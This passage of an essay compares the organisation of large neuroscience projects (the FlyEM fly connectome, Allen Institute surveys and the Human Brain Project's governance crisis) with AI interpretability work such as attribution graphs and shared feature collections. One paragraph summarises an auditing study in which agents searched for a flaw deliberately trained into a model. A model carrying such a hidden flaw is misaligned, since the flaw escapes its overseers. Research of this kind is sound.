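| Half-brain map (2020) | About 25,000 neurons | over 50 |
| Male map (2025) | 166,691 neurons | 44 |

Rubin made his estimate before the fivefold improvement, so it was probably too low for the methods he had in mind. The medulla may not be typical of the rest of the brain, and an error of a factor of two either way would not be surprising. But the table suggests that in 2014, after several years of progress and a successful pilot, the team still needed about a hundredfold improvement to make the map affordable.

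*Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour* gives similar estimates for the central brain alone, which has roughly 40,000 neurons. It estimates that the proofreading required fell from about 2,000 person-years to about 30.

### How much the team left to software

The 2014 plan was to build a synapse detector that came close enough to human performance. The detector for the male map finds about 81% of the real connections, and about 82% of those it reports are real. A person would do better, but people could not have covered all 358 million sites.

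For synapses, human work became checking samples. Annotators marked every synapse in 114 small cubes spread over 81 regions of the nervous system, about 19,000 sites in all. Using these cubes, the team found that the detector was missing many synapses in the lamina, another part of the visual system, because some synapses there have a different shape. The team trained a new detector on those cubes and marked synapses in new cubes to test it. The team could easily have missed the problem if it had checked only the average or only a few regions.

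Part of the saving came from incomplete proofreading. The proofreaders examined every fragment in the male with more than 100 synaptic connections, and lowered that threshold to 50 in some regions. They left 84.6 million loose fragments, most with very few synapses. As a result, only 40.1% of the detected connections have proofread neurons on both sides.

The pipeline also determined what the map could show. In 2014 the team assigned 3.5% of its effort to finding gap junctions, but the half-brain map omits these electrical connections. Scheffer and colleagues explain that gap junctions don't show up at the resolution the team needed to finish in a reasonable time. Finer imaging might have revealed some of them but would have taken much longer. An organizer who standardizes a method for speed should therefore decide early which measurements the project can omit.

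### The core team and its partners

*Building the Team to Build the Connectome* (Plaza, 2019) describes FlyEM's staff during the work on the half-brain. Half of the team's roughly 22 people were technicians who annotated and analysed the images. The others were about five software and algorithm engineers, three experienced biologists, two managers and one expert in preparing samples.

These 22 people could not have made the map alone. Fifty person-years of proofreading in two years requires about 25 people working full time, more than twice the number of technicians. Janelia's shared services lent the team the rest of the proofreaders as it needed them. A funder who budgeted only for the 22 salaries on FlyEM's organization chart would pay for less than half of the proofreading.

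A steering committee guides the team. In 2014 it had nine members, including Rubin, the heads of several cooperating laboratories and Plaza, the team's manager. The laboratories supplied skills the core staff lacked. For example, Harald Hess worked on the microscopes and Stephan Saalfeld on aligning the images. The laboratories also had their own research goals, whereas the core staff worked only on the map.

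The partnership with Google began because FlyEM was producing images faster than it could analyse them. Viren Jain, who had run a laboratory at Janelia before moving to Google, wanted a hard problem to develop image segmentation on. The two groups shared data and tracked how well Google's software followed the fibres. Janelia then did the imaging and proofreading, while Google did the segmentation. Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) reports that a group in Cambridge shared the proofreading and labelling of the male map.

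Plaza attributes the success of Janelia's partnership with Google to clear roles and a shared wish for a large connectome. Each side also had something the other could not easily get. Google had machine-learning expertise and computing power, and Janelia had the images and people who could tell when the software was wrong.

### How better segmentation cut the proofreading

In older segmentation software, one program found the boundaries between cells, another filled in the areas inside them, and a third linked the filled areas into neurons. A small gap in a boundary could therefore cause an error that later programs passed along.

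Google's flood-filling networks replace all three steps. At each point the network uses the surrounding image and its earlier predictions of which parts belong to the cell, so it follows a fibre much as a person would. Rubin estimates that working with Google made the project more than ten times faster. He championed the project for years and gives no measurement, so the number is best read as an informed impression.

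Google's newer system, PATHFINDER, adds another kind of check. After segmenting the images and proposing ways to join the fragments, it assesses whether the combined shape is plausible for a neuron. This can catch errors that software examining only the point where two fragments meet could miss. For example, two pieces of axon might appear to line up, but joining them might produce a cell with two cell bodies.

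PATHFINDER's developers report that it makes about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method on axons in mouse cortex, and that it could make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates assumed. The 44 person-years spent on the male fly do not reflect these gains, because the team segmented the fly with flood-filling networks. Januszewski and Jain acknowledge that checking and annotating a fly's brain still takes years of human effort.

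The proofreaders' decisions helped to automate some of their work. One of their tasks was to judge whether two neighbouring fragments, selected by the software, belonged to the same neuron. The team used these judgements to train a program called AutoProof to do the same task, then ran it on smaller fragments that nobody had examined. People checked a random sample of its proposed joins, and the team set the threshold for accepting a join so that only about 3% would be wrong.

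AutoProof made about 200,000 joins without further review. A person could do about 200 a day, so the same work would have taken 1,000 working days, or four person-years. The joins raised the share of completed connections by only 1.3 percentage points, and at the expected error rate about 6,000 of them are wrong. The team accepted this because each fragment carried few synapses. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, still describe manual proofreading as the bottleneck in scaling up connectomics.

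Proofreading and database software mattered too. By 2014 the team had learned that a small inconvenience in a proofreading tool could add thousands of mouse clicks. It was also building a database that would record every change and let people in different places work on the same images. Until then, the team had divided the images among proofreaders, and one person often had to put the pieces back together.

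### Making and reading an attribution graph

Interpretability researchers have manual work that grows with every behaviour they study, though they don't need microscopes. One of their main products is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others when a model produced one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

The researchers first train a substitute for part of the language model. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has only a few features active at a time. It predicts what the neurons in a layer will contribute to later calculations, rather than reconstructing the layer's activity as an autoencoder does. The training takes a lot of computing time, but the researchers have to do it only once for each model.

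They then run a prompt through the model and record the active features. The substitute is never exactly right, so the software adds a correction wherever it differs from the real model. It also holds fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point. With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

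influence = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The software calculates these influences and removes the features that have little effect on the answer. The remaining features may still form a large tangle. A researcher names each one, groups those with similar meanings and follows the strongest paths to the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce the answer.

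In an example with invented numbers, the Texas features have an activity of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to the output "Austin", so they contribute 2. The features for naming a capital contribute 1.5 and a direct path from Dallas contributes 0.5, so half of the total of 4 comes from the Texas features. A reader might conclude that the model first works out the state and then its capital, with some help from a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

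The graph describes the substitute as well as the model, so the researchers had to test this interpretation on the model itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a model that had only memorized the answer for Dallas would be unlikely to name California's capital.

### The labour in each graph

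In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits behind a prompt took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

If a few hours means three, and failures take as long as successes, each explained prompt takes 12 hours of work. In the 44 person-years spent proofreading the male fly connectome, researchers could then explain about 7,300 prompts. That would be a substantial body of work, but a popular language model receives that many prompts in very little time, and each graph covers only one prompt.

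The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves whether an insight was satisfying, so the figure of a quarter is not a success rate in the usual sense. The share could be lower for randomly drawn prompts, or higher if the researchers tended to choose difficult ones.

Each prompt might take less time to analyze as the work goes on. A feature for Texas can appear in many graphs, and researchers need to name it only once. Knowing the fly's cell types helped FlyEM in the same way. The paths between features are less reusable because they depend on the prompt. Reading them would probably take up a growing share of the time, as marking synapses did at FlyEM.

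Attribution graphs also leave out part of the mechanism, much as some connectomes leave out gap junctions. Holding attention fixed makes the calculation much easier, but the graph then can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. If that was the important part of the computation, a researcher could spend hours on the graph and learn little, and making more graphs by the same method would not help.

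### Automatic labels and AI agents

Researchers have automated the naming of features more than any other stage. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read pieces of text on which a neuron was active and described what they had in common. Then, using only that description, it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. The description scored higher the closer the prediction was to the real activity.

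The method covered all 307,200 neurons, which no team would have labelled by hand. Only a little over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 would mean that the description predicted the neuron's activity perfectly. Some of the low scores were due to GPT-4's limitations, but neurons that respond to a mix of things have no good short description. Researchers have since applied the same approach to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are often easier to describe.

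Making the graphs has become easier too. In 2025 Anthropic released software for producing them, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone generate and explore graphs for several open-weight models. Now that graphs and draft labels are so easy to produce, people spend most of their time judging whether a label is right, deciding which features belong together and designing a test.

AI agents can take on some of that too. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) describes an agent with tools for questioning a model, searching its training data and inspecting its features. Researchers had deliberately trained a flaw into the model. A single investigation found the cause 13% of the time, and combining the results of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so an organizer should measure what current ones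 can do before deciding how many people to hire.

This measurement could follow FlyEM's example. Suppose software labels a million features and people check 1,000 of the labels, drawn at random. If 900 are correct, the accuracy across all the labels is probably between 88% and 92%. At five minutes per label, the check takes about 83 hours. The sample should also include enough features from every layer and every broad type, because the average could hide a group on which the labelling fails, as it did in the lamina.

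The harder decision is which labels to accept without review. FlyEM let AutoProof join small fragments because a mistake that affects a few synapses does little harm to the map. An interpretability team that cares about safety can't leave features to software in the same way just because they are rarely active, since a rare feature may be involved in a dangerous behaviour.

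## Running standardized surveys and shared instruments

Whereas FlyEM had one map to finish, the Allen Institute for Brain Science makes surveys, large collections of measurements that its staff gather without a particular hypothesis so that other scientists can use them in many ways. It takes on a few big projects at a time and gives them to teams of specialists who follow fixed protocols, rather than to independent laboratories. The institute releases the data once they pass quality checks, often years before its own scientists publish a paper about them.

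Interpretability researchers already share some work this way when one group trains a collection of features that many others use. The institute's record shows what resources such sharing takes, who benefits and which questions it leaves out.

### The gene atlas

When Paul Allen founded the institute in 2003, he asked for a map of the mouse brain within three years. The first product was an atlas of gene expression, which shows where in the brain each gene is active, although Xconomy's *Allan Jones, the Force Behind Paul Allen's Vision for Brain Science* describes the map he requested as one of the brain's wiring. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes but uses only some of them, so expression patterns help biologists tell brain regions and cell types apart.

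The atlas suited a production line. Staff cut a brain into thin slices, stained them to reveal the activity of one gene, photographed them and went on to the next gene. The institute knew roughly how many genes a mouse has, so it could estimate the total work. It finished in 2006, having mapped about 20,000 genes.

The Allen Institute's founding director left within a year. Jones, who took over operations, told Xconomy that his predecessor was a big thinker who found implementation a challenge. Other scientists asked why Allen had not given the money to an existing centre, and some suspected that he wanted drug patents and doubted that he would give the data away. The institute did release its data, and *Big Science, Team Science & Open Science to Understand Mouse Cortex* (Koch, 2016) describes public release after quality control as its practice since 2004.

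### A ten-year programme on the cortex

In 2012 the institute began a ten-year programme on the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. The programme aimed to understand the structure and function of the cortex in mice and humans (Koch, 2014, *Exploring cortex in a high-throughput manner by building brain observatories*). Some teams would characterize every type of cell by its shape, its electrical behaviour and the genes it uses. Others would build brain observatories, central facilities that record the activity of neurons using a fixed protocol and share the data.

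By 2016 the institute had 310 staff and an annual budget of $75 million. About 100 people worked on the Allen Brain Observatory. The Allen Institute's *Multiscale Approaches to Move Science Forward* (2016) lists software developers, animal care technicians, microscope experts and mathematicians among them.

Few university laboratories could assemble such a group, and those that did would struggle to keep it together. Koch, Svoboda and colleagues (2022), in *Next-generation brain observatories*, point out that careful record-keeping and quality control are hard to sustain where students and postdocs soon move on. A permanent technician can run the same procedure for years. Most of the institute's staff would never lead a paper, so its leaders had to find other ways to motivate them. In an essay that GeekWire reported on in 2016, Koch and Jones recommended agreeing on specific goals, making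 decisions openly and sharing credit as widely as possible.

The institute's mouse pipelines all used the visual cortex of young adults from the same strain. They also mapped their measurements onto one three-dimensional atlas, which the institute had made by averaging 1,675 brains. Scientists could therefore compare a cell type's activity with its shape and gene expression, even though the measurements came from different animals.

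### One recording, from mouse to public file

Gene expression changes slowly, but a neuron in an awake animal can respond differently to the same picture a moment later. A survey of activity therefore needs many repetitions and many animals, and small differences in procedure could easily hide the effects scientists want to compare.

A recording uses a mouse engineered so that only a chosen class of neurons makes a protein that glows when the cell is active. Surgery to give the microscope a view of the brain takes one day, and the mouse then has two weeks to recover. Staff next find the boundaries of the visual areas by measuring faint changes in the light that the brain's surface reflects. The mouse spends time getting used to the apparatus before the recordings begin.

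During a recording, a clamp holds the mouse's head still under a two-photon microscope, which films the glowing cells below the surface. The mouse stands on a disk and can run freely. A screen displays stripes, both moving and stationary, as well as scattered spots, photographs, film clips and plain grey. The full set lasts three hours, so staff divide it into three one-hour sessions. By the end of 2016 the institute had released 348 sessions, three from each of 116 locations in the cortex.

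After the last session, staff image the whole brain to place the recorded cells in the common atlas. Software finds each cell in the film, separates its light from that of its neighbours and measures its brightness over time. Recordings that pass the quality checks go into one file per session, together with the times of the pictures, the mouse's running speed and its pupil size. The institute uploads the file to three public sites and provides software for searching and reading it.

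de Vries, Siegle and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, explain why they settled on this mixture. A simple table of each cell's favourite stripe direction would have been easy to use, but only for people interested in stripe directions. Raw films alone would have been useless to most scientists, who have neither the time nor the money to build their own processing software. The institute therefore released both the processed activity and the raw data.

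Releasing the raw data also let outsiders check the institute's processing. For a second survey, staff recorded with Neuropixels, thin silicon probes covered in electrodes, and used a program to assign electrical pulses to neurons. Another group later ran six such programs on the data from one session. More than 1,000 supposed neurons appeared in only one program's output, and just 73 appeared in the output of five or more. Tests on simulated data suggested that most neurons found by only one program were false positives.

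An interpretability team could compare separately trained sparse autoencoders in the same way, but a feature that only one autoencoder learned, such as "red circle" in the network of coloured shapes, could still be legitimate.

### How few cells fit the textbook

In the 1950s and 60s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in cats and monkeys that respond to specific images, such as a dark bar at one angle in one part of the visual field. Their work became the standard account of how the visual cortex works. They had to search with a single electrode until they found a cell that responded, so nobody knew how typical those cells were.

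The observatory's staff could sample neurons without first checking that they responded to anything. In 2020 a team led by Saskia de Vries published an analysis of nearly 60,000 neurons from 243 mice, covering six visual areas and four layers of the cortex. According to the announcement, reprinted in Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work The Way We Thought*, fewer than 10% followed the textbook model. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably, but in a more specialized way than the model predicts. The rest were active but did not respond reliably to anything on the screen.

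In round numbers, that is at most 6,000 textbook cells, about 36,000 specialized ones and 18,000 that nobody could explain. De Vries said the earlier studies were not mistaken but described only a small fraction of the cortex.

The exact percentages are less certain. A cell that ignored these pictures might respond to others, or to a picture that the mouse had learned to care about. The classic studies also used cats and monkeys, whose vision is much sharper at the centre of their gaze. De Vries and colleagues later warned that a simple comparison of the same brain areas shows substantial discrepancies between the institute's two surveys, one made with microscopes and the other with probes. Scientists can reconcile them only by allowing for the biases of each instrument and the later processing. A fixed protocol makes errors consistent, which helps when comparing areas but doesn't make the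 measurements accurate.

Similarly, interpretability researchers had found many neurons with neat meanings, but when GPT-4 described the neurons in GPT-2 XL, very few of its descriptions scored well. In both fields, a broad survey gave a much less tidy picture than the examples researchers had chosen to publish.

### Who used the recordings

The institute released the first recordings in July 2016, more than three years before its main paper on them. By the end of 2022, de Vries and colleagues had counted 104 papers and preprints that reused the two surveys, with first authors at 50 institutions. One group used the Neuropixels recordings to check its own results and posted a preprint less than a month after the data came out.

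Most public data in neuroscience attract far less interest. De Vries and colleagues also examined CRCNS, a repository that one laboratory started in 2008. Scientists had reused 28 of its 150 datasets at least once, and only four of them more than ten times. CRCNS lets each laboratory package its data as it likes, so every new dataset takes effort to learn. The Allen surveys came with a common format, detailed documentation, software and a summer workshop. They were also unusually large, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in reuse came from better packaging.

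The institute's own staff made this count, and it measures use rather than importance. It may well be too low. De Vries and colleagues mention another laboratory's dataset that has five citations on Google Scholar, though probably more than 100 papers have used it. They regret not giving their own releases permanent, citable identifiers.

They also interviewed eight scientists who had published papers based on the data. These users praised the documentation but complained about slow downloads and unclear processing steps. When the institute updated its files to a newer version of the standard format, older copies of its own software could no longer read them. The interviews did not include people who gave up before publishing, who would probably have had more complaints.

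Researchers have continued to reuse the Neuropixels survey. *Locomotion selectively enhances visual speed encoding in mouse medial higher visual areas* (Horrocks and Saleem, 2025) uses it to study how running affects vision. *HIPPIE*, a 2026 paper on a model for analysing electrical recordings, combines the survey with data from several other laboratories and includes no new experiments.

### Questions the designers did not ask

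One objection to a fixed protocol is that its data are useful only for the questions its designers had in mind. The mice in these surveys watched a screen and had nothing to learn or decide, so the recordings would seem to be of little use to a scientist studying smell or memory.

That turned out to be only partly true. The Neuropixels probes had to pass through the hippocampus, a region important for memory, to reach their targets, and they recorded there as well. At least three groups used these recordings. One found that many hippocampal neurons respond to particular moments of a film, and that this selectivity disappears when the frames are in random order but persists in the visual cortex.

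Another group examined 2,365 neurons and found that showing a striped pattern once weakened a cell's response to the same pattern for up to 22 seconds, even when other patterns came in between. The survey's designers had not planned to study this, but they had shown the same patterns many times in varying order, which the analysis required.

Such discoveries depend on luck, because researchers can only analyze the experiments that the survey happened to include. One group found evidence in the survey about how two visual regions synchronize their activity, but had to silence part of the cortex in its own mice to test the explanation. Several users whom de Vries and colleagues interviewed wanted the survey to use different pictures, chosen in consultation with other scientists.

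### OpenScope and the price of flexibility

The Allen Institute responded with OpenScope, a programme in which outside scientists propose experiments and the institute's staff carry them out. Astronomers have long shared telescopes in this way. The institute's *New OpenScope projects aim to shed light on how we process our visual world* describes one project, in which Pamela Reinagel of the University of California San Diego studied rapid bursts of activity in visual neurons.

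Applicants first send a two-page letter of intent. Reviewers then request a six-page proposal from the most promising, and a panel of outside experts judges it for feasibility and scientific merit. Reviewers and applicants do not know one another's identities, which makes it harder to favour famous laboratories and should help people who have lacked the equipment to build a reputation.

An NIH grant funds the experiments, so applicants pay nothing. A successful team chooses the paper's first and last authors and has sole use of the data for a year after the recordings end, and then the institute releases everything. Without this delay, an outside scientist who contributed a good idea could lose the credit for it. The surveys had no such delay, but their designers were not competing with the people who downloaded the data.

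In 2023 OpenScope also tried choosing a project from ideas that scientists posted on a public forum. The Allen Institute says applicants preferred the blinded track, and it decided to rethink the open one. It doesn't give the applicants' reasons, but fear of being scooped is a plausible one. The institute keeps even the winning proposals confidential because they reveal a team's longer-term plans.

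OpenScope made the observatory more flexible but did not turn it into a general laboratory. Staff encourage applicants to use the simplest design that answers their question. Fairhall calls OpenScope a limited version of a brain observatory, since it began with proposals about vision that its existing equipment could handle.

Its limits are partly a matter of arithmetic. The staff time for a recording is roughly:

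hours per recording = hours of set-up ÷ number of recordings + hours to make each one

Suppose a protocol takes 2,000 hours to develop and each recording then takes 20. With 400 recordings, the average is 25 hours per recording. If 40 outside teams each develop a new protocol and make ten recordings, the average rises to 220 hours. If all 40 instead use the original protocol and change only the pictures on the screen, which takes each team 50 hours, the average is 30 hours (5 for the original protocol, 5 for the change and 20 for the recording). The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why an organizer should standardize the parts that take longest to develop and let outside teams vary the parts that are quick to change.

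Koch and colleagues take much the same position in their proposal for larger observatories. They argue that a facility loses its economies of scale if it accepts any species, behaviour or measurement, but interests few researchers if it standardizes too much. They want interchangeable equipment and software, so staff can switch between tasks without rebuilding the apparatus.

They also propose two kinds of project. Individuals and small teams would use existing tasks to test a specific idea, and larger groups would develop new tasks suitable for recording across many brain regions. Successful new tasks could then become available to small teams. This would let the protocol change every few years without changing for every user.

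Seven of the proposal's 16 authors worked at the Allen Institute, so they had a stake in the idea. The authors admit that neuroscience rarely has a single goal as clear as finding the Higgs boson, which makes it harder to decide what a shared facility should do. OpenScope is evidence that outsiders will apply and that staff can run their experiments, but not that a facility many times larger would be good value.

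### After the ten years

The ten-year cortex programme ended in 2022. By then it had produced a public database of cell types, the two surveys of visual responses, and further recordings from mice performing a task. The institute had also contributed to the MICrONS map of mouse cortex. The programme did well at producing shared resources, but it did not explain the cortex, which had been its stated aim.

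By 2022, some of the observatory's scientists belonged to the institute's MindScope programme and others to a new division, the Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics. OpenScope is now a Neural Dynamics project. According to the Allen Institute's *OpenScope*, the observatory did not call for new proposals in 2025. Instead, the staff invited people to join a community project on predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input.

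The wider Allen Institute has also begun to invite project ideas from its staff. In 2025 staff submitted 40 proposals for its first internal Innovation Awards, and the institute sent them to outside experts for review. Koch had described the institute in 2016 as focused on a handful of large projects, and the awards add a competition among small ones.

Outsiders can also work with the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that has recorded activity across the mouse brain during a decision-making task. Simons Foundation's *International Brain Laboratory Accepting Applications for New Collaborative Projects* (2025) invited teams to propose large projects that would use the consortium's engineers, tools and protocols and start by summer 2026.

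### Shared instruments for neural networks

Interpretability researchers have also built several shared instruments. Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open-weight Gemma models. The Neuronpedia website produces attribution graphs and lets people look up a feature, see which texts activate it, and turn it up or down. The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, runs large models on shared computers. A researcher sends it a short program that reads or changes a model's activations and gets the results back.

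| Instrument | What it provides | Who pays | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | More than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2, mainly the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Autoencoders, and the substitutes that attribution graphs require | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters |
| Neuronpedia | Pages for examining features and making attribution graphs | Grants and donations | Open-weight models for which someone has trained features |
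| NDIF | Remote experiments on large models | US National Science Foundation, $9 million | The open-weight models that it hosts |

Gemma Scope is the closest of these to an Allen survey, because a well-funded organization did the expensive work once, by a uniform method, and gave away the result. Google put the computing required at about 15% of that used to train the 9-billion-parameter model, which is more than most university groups could afford. Neuronpedia resembles the institute's website and software, and suits students as well as specialists because it needs only a browser. NDIF is more like a telescope, because it mainly suits academics who have their own experiments in mind but lack the hardware to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

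The Allen Institute had to preserve its mouse recordings because nobody can record the same hour of a mouse's life again. Interpretability researchers have little need to archive an open-weight model's activations, since anyone can reproduce them. The trained autoencoders and the labels are more useful to share.

The objection to fixed protocols is weaker for Gemma Scope, because users can run whatever inputs they want and switch features off themselves. The remaining constraints come from choices Google made before training, such as the text it used and the number of features it allowed. Gemma Scope offers autoencoders of several sizes for some layers, so users can at least see how their conclusions change with the number of features.

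A shared collection of a language model's features probably goes out of date much faster than a survey of the mouse brain. Scientists still use recordings that the Allen Institute released in 2016, since the visual cortex of laboratory mice has not changed. Features trained on Gemma 2 do not carry over to Gemma 3, so Google had to train a new collection less than a year and a half after the first. A funder who wanted ten years of work on one set of features would need researchers to keep studying an old model while newer ones came out. Some would reasonably refuse, because the dangerous capabilities they worry about may appear only in newer models.

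These instruments all require access to a model's parameters, so outsiders can't use them on the private models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A program modeled on OpenScope could get around this. Outsiders would submit experiments, an independent panel would review them without knowing who had proposed them, and the company's staff would run the chosen ones and return the measurements without releasing the model.

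OpenScope's staff had no particular reason to care whether an applicant's hypothesis was right, but an AI company would care a great deal about an experiment that might show its model to be unsafe. The company would also control the equipment and the data. Blinded review would not remove this conflict of interest. At a minimum, the company would have to give up its say over which experiments the panel chose and commit in advance to a date for publishing every result.

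## Deciding who governs

A company that runs outsiders' experiments on its own model has a stake in the results. The Human Brain Project's leaders had a similar conflict of interest. The same few scientists decided what to study, divided up the money, received some of it, and sat on the boards meant to advise them. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested, and the dispute left an unusually full record of how a large research project can go wrong.

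### The promise of a simulated brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate a small column of rat cortex, about 100,000 neurons, on a supercomputer. In a 2009 talk, he proposed doing the same for the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and said it would take ten years.

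The European Commission was then planning its flagships, research programmes of about ten years and up to €1 billion each. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong—and How to Fix It*, officials feared that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing and wanted projects that would help its industry catch up. A jury of 25 experts, at least one of them a neuroscientist, chose two of the six finalists. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret even after the decision, to protect them from repercussions. In January 2013 it selected the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a form of carbon with uses in electronics.

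A competition for that much money encourages big promises. Christoph Ebell, who later became the project's executive director, told Scientific American that someone in a meeting would ask for more exciting wording, the promises would grow, and soon everyone, including the scientists, was repeating them.

The project's written aims were more cautious than Markram's talk. In a 2012 summary, reprinted in the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the aim was to lay "technical foundations" for brain research based on computing. The original grant proposal aimed to build shared computing infrastructure and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", according to the Commission's final evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). "Ultimately" could mean within ten years or long afterwards. Critics could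 judge the project by the talk and supporters by the proposal, and nobody had written a completion test to settle the disagreement.

The funding was also less certain than the headline figure. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, explain that the Commission would pay only about half, most of it to a core team. The rest depended on the goodwill of scientists outside the core, who would win grants from their own national agencies and then ask the project's management to admit them as "partnering projects".

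### The removal of cognitive neuroscience

Work began in October 2013 under a three-member executive committee led by Markram. Frégnac and Laurent asked why the Commission had given nearly all the power over a huge public project to one university and three scientists, two of whom worked there. Even public grants of a few tens of thousands of euros usually come with strict oversight. The graphene flagship, by contrast, put the leader of every subproject on its executive board.

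The committee soon had to plan the second phase, due to begin in 2016. At the end of May 2014 it decided to cut cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces things like decisions and emotions, from the core. Eighteen principal investigators lost their places. Their leader, Stanislas Dehaene, withdrew on 30 May, and Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* quotes his complaint that there was no need to rewrite the project months after it began. The new plan also dropped research on monkeys and other non-human primates.

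On 7 July, 154 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They argued that the project's approach had been too narrow from the start and was getting narrower, and that its governance was poor. They wanted the Commission to name the people who would review the second phase, and to put some of those reviewers on an outside steering committee that would make sure the project followed their advice. Otherwise, they said, the money should go to individual researchers through grants.

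The signatories also promised not to apply for partnering projects unless the Commission met their demands, which put half of the budget at risk. Frégnac and Laurent, one of whom had signed, warned that a boycott could leave the project's planned databases empty. More than 800 people eventually signed. Some critics later helped found the International Brain Laboratory, which has a very different structure.

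### The leaders' side of the argument

Markram told Nature that the critics were a minority of the project's participants and that the charge of secrecy was "entirely groundless". Karlheinz Meier, the physicist in charge of the computing and robotics section, said his own people were happy. He thought biologists might be less used to projects of this size than physicists are.

The leaders could also argue that they were returning to the project's purpose. The money came from an information technology programme, and even Nature described the original goal as promoting digital technology by supporting neuroscience and learning from it. If that was the goal, a core made up mostly of computing was defensible. Many neuroscientists had joined for a different reason, but the proposal they signed up to included a good deal about computers.

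Supporters compared the project with the Human Genome Project, which biologists had also criticized before it succeeded. Frégnac and Laurent replied that the genome project had well-defined goals and mostly technological problems. This seems right, because a geneticist in 1990 could describe a finished sequence, while nobody could say how to recognize a correct simulation of a human brain.

In a public reply quoted by The NESS (2014), the project's leaders said that the signatories of the protest had important concerns and invited them to a direct discussion. Markram also accepted several proposals from the project's advisory boards. Under these proposals, the subproject leaders would elect a chair who did not run a subproject, and would elect the executive committee for terms of at most three years. The Commission stood by the project. Robert Madelin, who ran the responsible department,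 said he was "pretty confident" that the coming review would resolve many of the complaints (Horizon 2020 Projects, *Madelin responds to Human Brain Project criticism*, 2014).

Both sides could quote the review that the Commission published in early March 2015. In a presentation to its funders, the Human Brain Project (2015) called the review positive and said the reviewers had rated it as a good project that had met many of its first-year goals. By then the project had four supercomputers ready and new prototypes of brain-inspired chips, and after 18 months it had 101 publications. According to Science|Business, the same review demanded "important corrective actions" and warned the project to avoid unrealistic expectations "at all costs". The two accounts are compatible, because the reviewers found decent progress in some of the subprojects and poor coordination between them.

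### How the mediators explained the failure

In autumn 2014 the project's board of directors set up a mediation committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project. Wolfgang Marquardt, the director of Germany's Jülich Research Centre, chaired it. On 26 February 2015, without waiting for the mediation committee's result, the board voted to disband the executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*. The 22-member board took over the executive committee's decisions.

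The mediators published their report in March, and all but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point. They found that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board, and through it the distribution of money among 112 institutions. Markram and several other board members also ran projects that benefited from these decisions. He belonged to all the advisory boards while also reporting to them. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Brain Program Mired in Crisis* quotes the mediators as saying that he was a member of every body that decided on, carried out or managed the work, and that he also supervised its administration and appointed members of the management team.

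Suppose a project leader proposes moving €5 million from experiments to simulation. He votes on the proposal, and part of the money goes to his own laboratory. A year later, his staff write a progress report for an advisory board he sits on. No one with a reason to object has the power to stop him at any stage. This can go badly even if he sincerely believes that simulation is the best use of the money, because the arrangement removes the people most likely to tell him otherwise.

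The mediators judged the science less harshly than many of the critics did. The World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) quotes them calling the project "visionary" but "overly ambitious" about both simulating the whole human brain and the likely health benefits. They supported the computing platforms. Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015) reports that they wanted the project to divide the simulation into smaller, better-defined problems, each modelling a specific part of the brain's anatomy or function.

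At least two of the mediators had ties to the dispute. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, had signed the open letter. Marquardt's research centre employed one of the project's senior scientists and hosted one of its supercomputers. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and including people from both sides may have helped both sides accept them. But they show how hard it is to find knowledgeable reviewers with no connection to a project that involves so much of its field.

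### What the project adopted

The project's governance changed quickly. In March the board voted to set up separate bodies for governance, evaluation, science and budgets, according to Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2015). A working group that included directors of large research organizations such as CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, then designed a new structure with a stakeholder board at the top, a directorate to run the project, another board to lead the science, and outside advisers. Every group, including Markram's, would have to reapply for money every two years. The project also planned to become its own legal entity so that no single institution could control it.

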